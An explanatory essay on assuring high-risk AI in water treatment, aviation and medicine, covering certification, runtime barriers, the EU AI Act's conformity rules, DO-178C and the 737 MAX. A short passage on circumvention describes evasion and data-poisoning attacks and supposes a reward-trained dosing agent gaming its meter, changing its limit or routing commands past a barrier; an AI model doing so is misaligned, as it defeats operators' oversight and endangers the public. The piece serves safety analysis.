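# Assuring high-risk AI in critical sectors: certification and technical enforcement

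## What assuring a high-risk AI system means

Assurance is justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and also the work that produces that confidence. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power, medicine and road transport have done this work for decades, mostly on machines and software that people designed piece by piece. Companies and public bodies are now introducing artificial intelligence in these sectors. The established methods fit much of this AI badly because its behaviour comes from training on data, not from people designing each part.

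Grounds for confidence in a high-risk AI system can come from certification or technical enforcement. Certification is a formal statement by an assessor that a product, process or organisation meets set requirements. It relies on trust in the assessor and in the developer's evidence. Technical enforcement prevents unsafe behaviour with a mechanism that acts while the system runs and does not depend on anyone's promise. The mechanism is usually a barrier outside the AI that checks, alters or blocks the AI's actions before they take effect.

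### Hazard, risk and three high-risk systems

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) takes its core terms from the US military's standard for system safety. A hazard is a real or potential condition that can lead to harm, a mishap is the event that does the harm, and risk combines the mishap's severity with its probability. For example, a tank of concentrated disinfectant piped to a town's water supply is a hazard, whoever or whatever runs the pump, and an overdose that reaches the taps is a mishap. Replacing the person at the pump with an AI controller does not remove the hazard, but it changes the probability of an overdose, perhaps for the better.

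In practical terms, a use of AI is high-risk when a wrong output can lead to death, serious injury or the loss of an essential service. The EU AI Act instead defines high-risk uses by legal category. AI can be high-risk even when it doesn't control anything. Daedalean, for example, built a landing system for small aircraft that uses a neural network to find the runway in images from a nose camera, then shows the pilot how far the aircraft has strayed from the glide path. The pilot does all the flying, but *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), still treats the system as able to contribute to failures up to "Hazardous", one step below "Catastrophic". If the same network were connected to an autopilot, it could contribute to worse failures.

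At the water-treatment plant in Drayton Valley, Alberta, an AI system adjusts the dose of coagulant throughout the day without waiting for approval. Coagulant is a chemical that clumps fine particles so that filters can catch them. Alberta Municipalities, in *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations*, credits the project with a 13% cut in chemical use. The vendor, RL Core, reports in *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* that the plant's average response time fell from twelve hours to one, and that the agent works within "guardrails" that the operators manage.

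The third system is a hypothetical diagnostic tool that reads chest scans and moves the urgent ones to the top of a radiologist's list. It doesn't prescribe anything, but if it puts a scan showing a collapsed lung at the bottom of the list, the patient waits, and no one in the department has any reason to look sooner.

The dosing agent is riskier in part because no person stands between it and the pump, but having a person in the loop reduces risk only to the extent that the person can disagree with the AI and sometimes does. At a wastewater plant in Tucson, Arizona, where a model only recommended how much air to pump in, operators followed the recommendations 65% of the time, according to *Development and deployment of data driven optimization models*. That figure is consistent with operators using their own judgement. In *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence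 in operational technology* (2025), CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, warn that such judgement can fade, because staff who rely on an AI can miss what it misses and lose the skill to run the plant by hand. They also say that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants.

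### The conditions attached to any claim of safety

Assurance cannot cover everything, and Kapusta and colleagues define it with two limits. The system must be operating within its defined scope, and the risks it introduces must not be unacceptable. They therefore accept that some risk will remain.

The scope, which engineers call the operating domain, is the set of stated conditions under which a system is meant to work and for which its evidence holds. For the landing aid, EASA lists altitude, glide slope, sideways deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather, plus brightness and contrast because the system uses a camera. The permitted range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. Daedalean's evidence covers hard-surface runways in daylight and good visibility, so it can't be used to judge how the system would perform on a grass strip at dusk.

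When a system leaves its operating domain or breaks down, someone or something has to bring it to a safe state, a condition in which the hazard is under control. The standard example is a shut-down reactor with working cooling. Safe states for the three AI systems are less clear-cut. A waterworks can close its outlet and supply the town from storage, but only until the storage runs out. A diagnostic tool can switch itself off, which is safe if the hospital has enough radiologists to manage without it. An aircraft on final approach cannot simply stop. The landing aid can withdraw its guidance and signal the pilot to break off the landing, but the pilot still has to land somewhere.

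Designers of dangerous plants rarely rely on one protection, so they install several and count on them not to fail together. A common-cause failure is one fault or event that disables several protections that were meant to fail independently. If two protections each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands (1,000 × 1,000). But if both depend on a power supply that drops out once in 10,000 demands, the pair fails about once in 10,000, a hundred times more often, and a third protection on the same supply would barely help. In AI systems, the shared element may be harder to see than a power supply. For example, two neural networks from different suppliers can have the same blind spot because both learned from similar images.

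### Four things to examine

An examiner who wants grounds for confidence can look in four places. Take the dosing controller again:

| Object | What the examiner looks at | When |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation | Whether the vendor employs competent people, keeps records and reports incidents | Before approval, then at intervals |
| The development process | How the vendor set requirements, chose data, trained the model and checked the result | During development |
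| The finished product | How the controller performs on tests that represent the plant | Before use and after changes |
| Each action | Whether this dose, at this moment, lies within a safe limit | Before the pump receives the command |

Certification covers the organisation, the process and the product. Evidence of how people work and how the product performed in tests is used to judge whether it will probably be safe in future use. Technical enforcement constrains each action without having to predict the AI's behaviour. It requires a correctly stated limit, an accurate sensor and a working barrier. The barrier is itself a product that someone has to examine, so the two approaches overlap more than their advocates sometimes suggest.

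How much weight the prediction can bear depends on what sort of product it is about, and here learned components cause the trouble.

### Why a learned component is harder to assure than written code

A learned component is one whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written instructions. In a neural network, training gradually adjusts a great many numerical parameters until the outputs match the examples closely enough. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) sorts the difficulties this creates for certification into seven categories, from specifiability to verifiability. Three problems underlie most of them.

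In conventional software, a reviewer can trace each requirement to the code that implements it. If a rule for a waterworks forbids any dose above a set maximum, a programmer writes a line that compares the dose with the maximum. The reviewer can also trace each line back to a rule and question any line that has none. Training a model produces no such lines. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) explains that a parameter can be traced to a requirement only through the data that shaped it, and that the inner layers of some models are hard to trace even this way. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a developer can link a requirement to training examples and test cases to show that particular instances work, but cannot show that every instance will. It suggests either running more tests or narrowing the requirement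 to state which cases the system can and cannot detect. Narrowing the requirement increases confidence but makes the product less useful.

The training data also act as part of the specification, whether or not anyone intends it. Developers turn to machine learning largely because they cannot write down exactly what they want. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) gives the example of recognising a pedestrian. No one has a complete specification for this task, and a list of shapes and sizes would leave out somebody carrying a mattress. Yet ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle electronics that the paper examines, assumes complete safety requirements for each component. The training set stands in for the missing requirements, but the paper argues that it is not an adequate substitute. Training does not check the specification either, because a model's fit to its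 examples is little evidence that those examples describe the task correctly.

If the data serve as a specification, someone should review them as one. In practice, this seems to be lacking. In the interviews for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), four practitioners said they had no guidelines or process for selecting training data, and six described missing requirements on how varied the data must be or when a set counts as complete. The study is small and a few years old. The landing aid is an example of more careful work. People marked the four corners of the runway in every image, separate groups prepared the training and test data, and the developers split the images so that the test would not consist only of runways the network had already seen.

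Behaviour outside the training data is hard to predict, and this is the problem that worries safety engineers most. Each image that reaches the landing aid's network has 512 by 512 points in three colours, or 786,432 values. With 256 levels for each value, the number of possible images runs to about 1.9 million digits. Nearly all of them are meaningless noise, but the meaningful remainder is still far too large to test. Engineers cope with such numbers elsewhere by relying on smoothness: a bridge that holds ten tonnes and twelve tonnes will hold eleven. EASA writes the corresponding property for a model *f* as

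‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

which means that whenever two inputs differ by less than δ, the outputs differ by less than ε. If this holds everywhere with a usefully small ε, a test at one point vouches for its neighbours. Neural networks often lack the property where it is needed. Kapusta and colleagues warn that small changes to an input may produce chaotic changes in the output.

Such changes occur in ordinary use. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer et al., 2025) says that one can expect slight differences between training and deployment in any physical system, because of sensor noise, production tolerances or recalibration. It also finds that performance can degrade rapidly once conditions differ from those of the experiment. Training prepares a system least well for rare cases. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) notes that even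 a representative training set may contain few safety-critical cases, because such cases are rare in life.

A partial answer is to monitor for inputs outside the operating domain and hand over control when they appear. This catches what EASA calls an outlier, an input beyond the range of at least one listed parameter. It misses a "novelty", an input that falls within every listed range but should count as outside the domain, because the developers left the relevant parameter off the list. For example, developers who listed altitude, weather and brightness may not have considered a runway with fresh markings painted beside the old ones.

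Assurance of learned components is still possible. EASA's approach, "learning assurance", moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data, the training and the tests. Its 2024 guidance doesn't cover reinforcement learning (training by reward), the method used to train the Drayton Valley agent. EASA (2026) proposed a successor that would cover it and took comments until August 12, 2026.

### Accidents and circumvention

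Everything so far concerns accidental failure. Deliberate circumvention is different because an attacker searches for weaknesses rather than encountering them by chance. Suppose a vision system misreads one random input in ten million. That may be tolerable as an accident, but someone who has found that input and can produce it at will can make the system fail every time. A failure rate measured in ordinary use is therefore almost no evidence of resistance to attack. Attacks also undermine the independence of protections, because one person with the right keys can switch off two protections that would never fail on the same day by chance.

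Outsiders are the most familiar threat. EASA describes evasion, in which an attacker alters the inputs, for instance by projecting images onto a runway so that a landing aid reports an object there. It also describes poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data or the model itself. Kapusta and colleagues show how an organisation can overlook both. A penetration-testing team checks a robot's software for the usual vulnerabilities, and a safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable, but neither considers what a doctored image would do. The robot can pass both reviews and still be sent the wrong way by a patterned sticker in its path.

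An operator has easier access and sometimes a motive. Guardrails that operators manage, as at Drayton Valley, are a sensible protection against a controller that drifts, but they don't protect against a manager who widens them to save on chemicals or runs the system outside its operating domain to avoid stopping the plant.

An AI can circumvent its safeguards without malice. Training by reward strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score. If the score depends on a meter that measures cloudiness, making the meter read low raises the score as much as making the water clear. An agent that only moves a dosing set-point has little room for this, but one that can write and run code has much more. It might reach its target by changing the limit, or by sending its command along a route that no barrier covers.

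Certification and technical enforcement differ most in how much they depend on the operator's good faith. An assessor learns a lot from honest records but very little from doctored ones, and has usually left by the time an operator changes the settings. A technical barrier works the same way whatever anyone intends, as long as the people and programs with a reason to defeat it cannot reach it. But the operator normally owns the room where the barrier is installed, and so may have access to it.

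### Four positions

Four positions have grown out of these difficulties:

- Rely on certification, with assessors who examine the organisation, the process and the product before use and keep watch afterwards.
- Rely on technical enforcement, with a barrier that checks every command and makes unsafe actions impossible whatever the AI or its operator intends.
- Require the operator to argue, in a structured and evidenced safety case, that this system is safe for this use in this place.
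- Certify the barrier instead of the AI, and hold the small, checkable part to the strict standard that the learned part cannot meet.

Few advocates of certification, safety cases or technical enforcement would put a learned controller in charge of a reactor based on test scores alone. They disagree about how much testing and mathematical proof can establish about a learned component, whether an approval still holds after the developer retrains the model, and whether people can write safety rules precisely enough for a technical barrier to apply. A correct diagnosis, for example, is harder to specify than a maximum dose. Certification and safety cases also need assessors who understand machine learning and are independent of the firms they assess, while enforcement needs hardware that an operator with time, tools and physical access cannot secretly bypass.

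## The case for certification, and how the EU AI Act applies it

A technical barrier can apply only the rules that someone has written, and advocates of certification point to hazards that no one has reduced to a rule. At a waterworks, a barrier can keep the dose of coagulant below a maximum. It can't detect that the developers trained the controller on two unusually dry years, that the one engineer who understood it has left, or that no one has cleaned the cloudiness meter since spring. An assessor who reads the records, interviews the staff and walks round the plant can find all of this. The assessor's judgement is even more necessary for the chest-scan tool, whose output has no such maximum. The assessor has to ask which hospitals supplied the training scans, how often the tool missed a collapsed lung, and whether radiologists still read the scans at the bottom of the list.

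Learned components strengthen the case for assessing the firm as well as the product. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that a one-time inspection of an AI system is inconclusive if its behaviour changes through continued learning or is too opaque to predict. An assessor therefore has to examine how the firm deals with changes and surprises. This means reviewing its quality management system (the written procedures and responsibilities by which it designs, tests and monitors its products) and returning later to see whether the firm follows it. All four authors work for Germany's national accreditation body, which checks the competence of assessors, so they have a professional interest in outside assessment.

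The remaining argument for certification is that a body with legal powers can refuse approval, attach conditions or withdraw permission, and has to answer for its decision. A barrier might stop the overdose without correcting the neglect that led to it, whereas a firm that could lose its market has a reason to fix a problem before anyone is hurt.

The case for certification depends on an outside assessor who examines the system, sees honest evidence and can refuse to certify it. The EU AI Act, in force since August 1, 2024, provides such an assessor for only some high-risk systems.

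### Two routes into "high-risk"

The first route, in Article 6(1), covers AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, regulated by an EU law listed in Annex I. Such a system is high-risk if that law requires an outside body to assess the product. For products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, lifts and toys, the AI Act's requirements apply alongside the product law. Very little of the Act applies to products in Section B, such as aircraft and road vehicles, and the EU has to write matching requirements into the law for each sector.

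The second route, in Article 6(2), applies to the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. The critical infrastructure entry covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

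The definition of "safety component" therefore matters on both routes. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed it in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for the non-safety aspects of performance, convenience or similar matters doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

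The failure test should cover a dosing controller if a wrong dose could make the water unsafe, even if the vendor presents it as a way to save chemicals. The European Commission applied the same reasoning to household gas appliances in its draft guidelines of May 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), the Commission counts software that optimises combustion in these appliances as a safety component, even if the provider describes it purely in terms of efficiency, because a failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that human involvement has no effect on classification under the draft.

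The provider still makes the first decision about whether a system is high-risk. The provider is the firm that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. It describes the system's intended purpose. For a use listed in Annex III, it may conclude under Article 6(3) that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. It must document that conclusion and register the system, and national authorities can ask for the reasoning.

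Some dangerous products are not covered by the first route, because it depends on how older laws classified them. If a product law doesn't require outside assessment, the AI in the product isn't high-risk under Article 6(1), even if adding AI made the product more dangerous. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made medical devices, most of which are exempt from outside assessment, including custom software for treatment decisions that could kill a patient.

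### What the provider has to do

Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for the system, and Article 17 sets requirements for the organisation that provides it. The questions in the last column are examples for a dosing controller.

| Article | What the provider must do | A question for a dosing controller |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and judge whether the rest is acceptable | What happens if the cloudiness meter drifts? |
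| 10, data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data | Do the data include floods and droughts? |
| 11, technical documentation | Keep a file that demonstrates compliance | Can an outsider reconstruct the tests? |
| 12, record-keeping | Build in automatic logging of events | Can investigators trace a bad dose afterwards? |
| 13, transparency | Tell users what the system can and can't do | Do operators know its operating domain? |
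| 14, human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system | Can the night shift switch to manual dosing? |
| 15, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each and maintain it | Could an intruder falsify the readings? |
| 17, quality management | Run documented procedures for design, testing, data and monitoring | Who can halt a release, and has anyone ever done so? |

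These duties cover much of what advocates of certification want an assessor to examine, but only in general terms. Article 10 requires representative data but can't specify how many floods a dosing controller's training data should include, and "appropriate" accuracy is open to wide interpretation until someone defines it for a given use.

### Harmonised standards and EN 18286

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard, and if it accepts the result, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. A provider that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume its system meets the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers, as the Commission explains in its request for AI standards. Providers may demonstrate compliance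 in other ways, but then they have to make the argument themselves.

The first standard to complete this process was EN 18286:2026, published in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements and guidance for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI. The law firm Arthur Cox reports in its *Horizon Scanner* (2026) that the Commission cited the standard through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 and that the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its legal effect from October 14, 2026.

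An auditor who applies a quality management standard checks whether the firm has a procedure for choosing training data, whether someone is responsible for it and whether records show that people follow it, but doesn't measure how well a particular AI system works. EN 18286 isn't specific to any sector, so it can't set a maximum miss rate for collapsed lungs or specify how a dosing controller should respond to a faulty meter. ANEC, a consumer organisation that helped write the standard, praises it in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) for turning legal requirements into processes that people can verify. Such processes are a real improvement on vague duties, but a developer can follow a documented testing procedure exactly and still choose tests that leave out the hardest cases.

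Standards for the system itself are further behind. The logging standard, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026), was still a draft in July 2026. In late 2026, a provider could therefore obtain a presumption that its organisation complied with the Act, but not that its AI was accurate or robust. The people who write the remaining standards will decide much of what the law requires in practice, and outsiders find it hard to follow their work. On November 27, 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make this work more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

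Many vendors already advertise a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The certificate covers the organisation's management and carries no presumption of conformity under the Act. It is also little evidence that the certifier can judge an AI system. Bodies that certify management systems work under EN ISO/IEC 17021-1, and Jacobs and colleagues point out that accreditation to that standard alone doesn't make a body competent to assess technical systems. A hospital that buys a chest-scan tool from a certified vendor has some evidence that the vendor manages its AI work in an orderly way, but almost none about how the tool ranks scans.

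### Who checks the system before sale

A conformity assessment is a procedure in which a provider, alone or with an outside body, shows that its product meets the legal requirements. The AI Act contains two such procedures.

*Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* sets out the procedure without an outside body. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements. It also verifies that its design process and its plans for monitoring after sale match the documentation.

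The other procedure, *Annex VII*, requires assessment by a notified body. This is an organisation that an EU member state has designated to carry out third-party assessments. The notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and monitors the quality management system afterwards. It can obtain the training and test data, and it must run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model. A notified body with these powers is close to the assessor that advocates of certification have in mind.

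Which procedure applies depends on how a system came to be high-risk:

| AI system | Place in the Act | Who assesses it before sale | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing controller at a waterworks | Annex III, critical infrastructure | The provider alone | December 2, 2027 |
| Remote face recognition | Annex III, biometrics | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | December 2, 2027 |
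| Chest-scan tool | Annex I, Section A | Normally a notified body, under medical-device law | August 2, 2028 |
| Self-evolving safety component of a machine | Annex I, Section B | A notified body, under machinery law | By August 2, 2028 |
| Landing aid for aircraft | Annex I, Section B | The aviation authority, under aviation law | No fixed date |

Providers of stand-alone AI for critical infrastructure assess their own systems. Article 43(2) prescribes internal control for every area of Annex III except biometrics, so no notified body takes part, however serious the hazard. The Omnibus didn't change this. Its new list of codes for the kinds of AI that a notified body can apply to assess covers AI in regulated products and biometrics, but not critical infrastructure. A vendor can still pay an outside auditor, but the law doesn't require it. The Commission can, under Article 43(6), extend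 the Annex VII procedure to the other areas without a new act of Parliament.

This seems backwards. A waterworks controller can harm a whole town, yet it gets less outside scrutiny before sale than a safety component in a lift. The drafters may have assumed that utilities are competent buyers, closely supervised by their own regulators. Some are, but the AI Act doesn't make this a condition of the lighter scrutiny.

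The certification regime is stronger for products in Section A, partly because the EU amended it in 2026. Jacobs and colleagues had found that, under some product laws, the original Act let a notified body examine the AI system without checking the provider's quality management. They also found that the Commission's draft of the Omnibus would have added this check but dropped the provisions on examining and testing the system. The final Omnibus includes both, along with surveillance afterwards. Where a product law lets manufacturers avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards, they may do so only if they also follow standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements for the system. EN 18286 doesn't count towards this because it covers the organisation rather than the AI system.

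The notified bodies also need assurance. In each member state, a national accreditation body checks whether assessors are competent and impartial, usually against one of the EN ISO/IEC 17000 series of standards. For Annex VII, the association of European accreditors recommends EN ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, because the work goes beyond auditing a management system. The Omnibus lets notified bodies that already assess Section A products judge the AI in them if earlier checks covered their independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028.

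After the assessment, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking, which allows the product onto the EU market. On a medical device assessed by a notified body, the marking carries that body's number, whereas on a dosing controller it is the provider's own statement that it has met the requirements.

### Monitoring after sale and the power to withdraw

Under Article 72, providers must collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use, following a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance on these plans, with a template. Providers must also report serious incidents. National market surveillance authorities can demand documents, order corrections and take a system off the market. Fines for breaches of the main duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

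For critical infrastructure, these authorities are the main outside check, and they act after a system is in use. They can ban a dosing controller, for example, but they do not approve it beforehand. The Commission's AI Office has exclusive powers over many systems built on general-purpose models, but the Omnibus leaves AI in critical infrastructure to national authorities. Under Annex VII, a notified body returns to audit the provider. Annex VI has no such surveillance, as Jacobs and colleagues note, so an authority may learn of a problem only from an incident report or a complaint.

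Conformity assessment also focuses on the provider, while some of the hazards in the strongest case for certification arise at the plant. Article 26 requires the operator (the "deployer" in the Act) to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. An operator that neglects its meters may breach these duties, but no assessor has to visit the plant before the controller goes into operation.

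### What the 2026 Omnibus postponed and moved

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for products. The Omnibus moved them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, because the standards and many of the national authorities weren't ready. The delay is reasonable because the regime can't work well without standards. But for more than a year, companies can introduce AI into critical infrastructure without having to do even a self-assessment under the Act.

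Some of that AI will stay outside the rules for much longer, because a system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so a vendor that sells one dosing controller in November 2027 can go on selling identical ones for years without a conformity assessment. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 at the latest, a deadline that may apply to many municipal waterworks.

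The Omnibus also changed how the Act's requirements apply to machinery and aviation. It moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, and the Commission must now add AI requirements to the machinery law. Those requirements must apply by August 2, 2028 and give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act's. In aviation, the Omnibus filled gaps in an earlier amendment, so more of the EU's implementing rules must take the AI Act's requirements into account. This duty is looser than the one for machinery, and it lets the aviation system and EASA design the rules for AI.

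### How much risk is acceptable?

Critics of certification can object that the Act does not define how much risk is acceptable. Article 9 requires the risk that remains after all precautions to be "judged to be acceptable", but it gives no figure, and under internal control the provider makes that judgment. Other fields are more specific. For example, engineers of industrial safety systems assign a safety function to one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range of permitted failure rates.

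Suppose one vendor accepts one dangerous overdose per plant every 100 years, and a competitor accepts one every 10,000 years. If each supplies 500 plants, the first vendor's customers would suffer five overdoses a year on average, and the second's would suffer one every 20 years. Both vendors could document their reasoning, complete the three checks of Annex VI and apply the same CE marking.

Defenders of the Act can reply that no single figure would suit both a dosing controller and a program that sorts job applications, and that unfair treatment can't be measured in failures per hour. They can add that the Act makes providers choose their measures and thresholds before testing and write them down, which gives an assessor specific choices to challenge. Sector standards can supply figures later. A legal limit might also provide little assurance if developers can't show that a learned component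 meets it.

The reply is convincing for the chest-scan tool, where a notified body with medical expertise can reject a threshold that is too lenient. It is much weaker for critical infrastructure, where the company that gains from a lenient threshold also chooses it, tests against it and signs the declaration. Numerical limits would also be easier to set for a dose than for a diagnosis. Until a harmonised standard contains such limits or the Commission brings in notified bodies, the Act gives a town little more than the vendor's own assurance before the controller is switched on.

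## How aviation certifies software, and why machine learning does not fit

Aviation sets a figure for acceptable risk and requires an outside authority to approve a design before anyone uses it. The EU AI Act does neither for a dosing controller. Aviation's software rules are also far more detailed than the Act's, down to single lines of code. They work well for conventional software, but a neural network can't satisfy several of them.

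### From a hazard to a software level

Before anyone writes software for an aircraft function, engineers carry out a functional hazard assessment. They list the ways the function could go wrong and work out what each would do to the aircraft and the people in it. For example, one function moves an airliner's horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that helps to hold the nose up or down. The function might stop working, in which case the pilots adjust the stabiliser themselves. It might also push the nose down when it shouldn't, which is much worse near the ground. Engineers call each of these a failure condition and place it in one of five severity classes. LDRA's *DO 178C Technical Briefing v2.1* explains that the class determines the design assurance level, from A to E, for the software involved.

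| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Level | Objectives | Objectives needing independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 | 33 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew close to its limits | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | 21 |
| Major | Discomfort or injuries, and much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | 8 |
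| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Can be higher than 1 in 100,000 | D | 26 | 5 |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E | 0 | 0 |

The objective counts come from Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing aircraft software. Other published tables have the same totals but list 30, 18, 5 and 2 objectives that need independence.

EASA's guidance on the systems of large aircraft, AMC 25.1309, explains where the billion-hour target came from. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes, and failures of aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. They then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the allowance equally among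 them:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The target therefore applies to each catastrophic failure condition, not to the aircraft as a whole. If 1,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year, a condition that just met the target would occur about once every 333 years across the fleet. That is too rare to observe in testing, so engineers calculate its rate from the measured failure rates of parts. A separate rule forbids any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

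Software doesn't fit into this calculation. A valve wears out, and its maker can measure how often. Code that contains an error fails whenever the triggering inputs occur and at no other time, so engineers can't look up a failure rate for it. Regulators instead require more rigorous development where a failure would do more harm. Level A means that the developer has met 71 objectives, not that the software fails less than once in a billion hours, and the standard warns engineers against using levels as failure rates. Confidence in Level A software rests on decades of experience with code that people developed this way.

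### What DO-178C requires

The standard is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes as ED-12C. Developers can propose another method, but nearly all use this one. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, a developer who uses DO-178C should satisfy every objective for the assigned level.

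Suppose the stabiliser function has the requirement "do not move the stabiliser if the two sensors disagree". The developer refines this into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to write code from. They specify how often to compare the readings, how large a difference counts as disagreement, and how long it must last. A reviewer must be able to trace every requirement to code and tests, and back. Some requirements come from a design choice, such as how to smooth a noisy signal, rather than from a higher-level requirement. DO-178C calls these derived requirements, and the developer has to send them to the safety engineers to check whether they create a new hazard.

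Testers write their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. This measure is structural coverage. If part of the code never ran, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code does something that nobody asked for. The standard sets a stricter measure at each higher level. Suppose the software blocks movement if "the sensors disagree and the flaps are up, or the pilot has pressed the cut-out switch":

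- At Level C, the tests must execute every statement.
- At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false.
- At Level A, they must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For the three conditions here, this takes at least four of the eight possible combinations.

For some objectives, someone other than the author must check the work, which is what "independence" means in the table. The authority agrees to the developer's plan at the start, reviews the work at several stages and receives a summary at the end that lists any known problems. It approves the software as part of the aircraft's design, for which it issues a type certificate.

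### The Boeing 737 MAX

All this work depends on the hazard assessment. For the Boeing 737 MAX, that assessment was wrong, and 346 people died in two crashes.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. When the nose was already high, the engines produced extra lift that made the nose rise more easily than the certification rules allowed. Boeing corrected this with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the stabiliser to push the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight. In its first version, MCAS also needed a second kind of signal and could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees at a time. During development, Boeing extended it to low speeds, dropped the second signal and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. If the pilots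 corrected the movement and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

Boeing classified an unwanted activation of the 737 MAX's MCAS software in normal flight as major, a less severe class than hazardous or catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would recognise and counter the problem within a few seconds. According to the final report of the US House transportation committee (2020), one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had described the result as catastrophic. The major classification allowed the system to rely on one sensor, which a catastrophic classification would have ruled out, and spared Boeing the more detailed failure analysis that the higher classes require.

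The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) might have challenged the classification, but it doesn't have the staff to check every finding itself. US law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf, and it eventually delegated approval of MCAS to Boeing employees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of regulators from ten jurisdictions, concluded in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

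On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA reminded pilots how to switch off the stabiliser's motor and let the MAX keep flying, although its analysts estimated that an unmodified fleet could have up to 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On March 10, 2019, a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The crew switched off the motor but couldn't turn the manual wheel against the force of the air. They switched the motor back on, MCAS acted again, and all 157 people aboard died. Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide within days.

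MCAS did what its requirements specified. DO-178C is a method for checking software against requirements, and it takes the hazard classification as given, so even Level A development could have produced the same system with fewer coding errors. An AI system could fail in the same way if its network passed every test but its designers overestimated how quickly a person would notice a wrong output.

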